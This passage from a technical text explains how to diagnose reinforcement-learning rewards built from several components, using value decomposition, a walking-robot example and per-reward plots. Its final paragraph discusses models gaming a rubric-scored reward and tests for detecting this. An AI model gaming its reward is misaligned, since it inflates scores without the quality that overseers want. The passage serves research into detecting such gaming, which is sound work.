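Developers can record components for diagnosis even if they train on the total. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for agents that learn a *value function*, an estimate of the future reward that each action will bring. When the reward is a weighted sum, so is its value function:

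value of an action = *w*₁ × value for component 1 + *w*₂ × value for component 2 + …

The agent learns an estimate for each component and adds them up to choose its actions. A simple version learned less well than the ordinary method, but it performed about as well after two changes.

The separate estimates show how much of each reward the agent expects, but a large expected reward doesn't necessarily affect its decisions. If the agent expects 100 points from one component whatever it does, that component can't change its choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence*, which is how much removing it changes the direction in which the agent would adjust its action. For a weighted sum, this equals how steeply the component's weighted value changes around the current action. Two components that pull equally hard in opposite directions can therefore both have high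 influence even though the agent's action doesn't change.

MacGlashan and colleagues used these measures on a simulated two-legged robot that gets points for moving forward and a penalty for falling. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so early in training it can settle into standing still, which is a local optimum of the total reward. The penalty had most of the influence then, and the robot's predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero. The researchers then started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The robot made more forward progress early on and learned faster.

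This is one of the few cases in which component scores helped identify a local optimum in gradient training and escape it. The remedy kept the summed score and changed one of its weights over time. This sped up learning but didn't make a new solution possible, since the ordinary method eventually learned to walk too.

The estimates describe only what the agent expects under its current behaviour, so they can't predict what it would learn with different weights. GRPO also has no value function to split. Developers using it can instead plot each reward's average and spread, or the multipliers if there are constraints. In the driving experiment, the multiplier for staying on the road dominated early in training. After about 2,500 steps, the collision multiplier rose sharply, which showed that the model had improved at staying on the road but was getting worse at avoiding collisions.

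In these plots, a gamed component looks like a successful one. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate distinguishes the two, but it requires stronger judges. They also propose a test that doesn't, in which the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt and then calculates how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. With the weaker judge, this likelihood stopped improving around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. But the panel scored answers against the same rubric, so this agreement doesn't show that the test would detect a decline in a quality the rubric omits.
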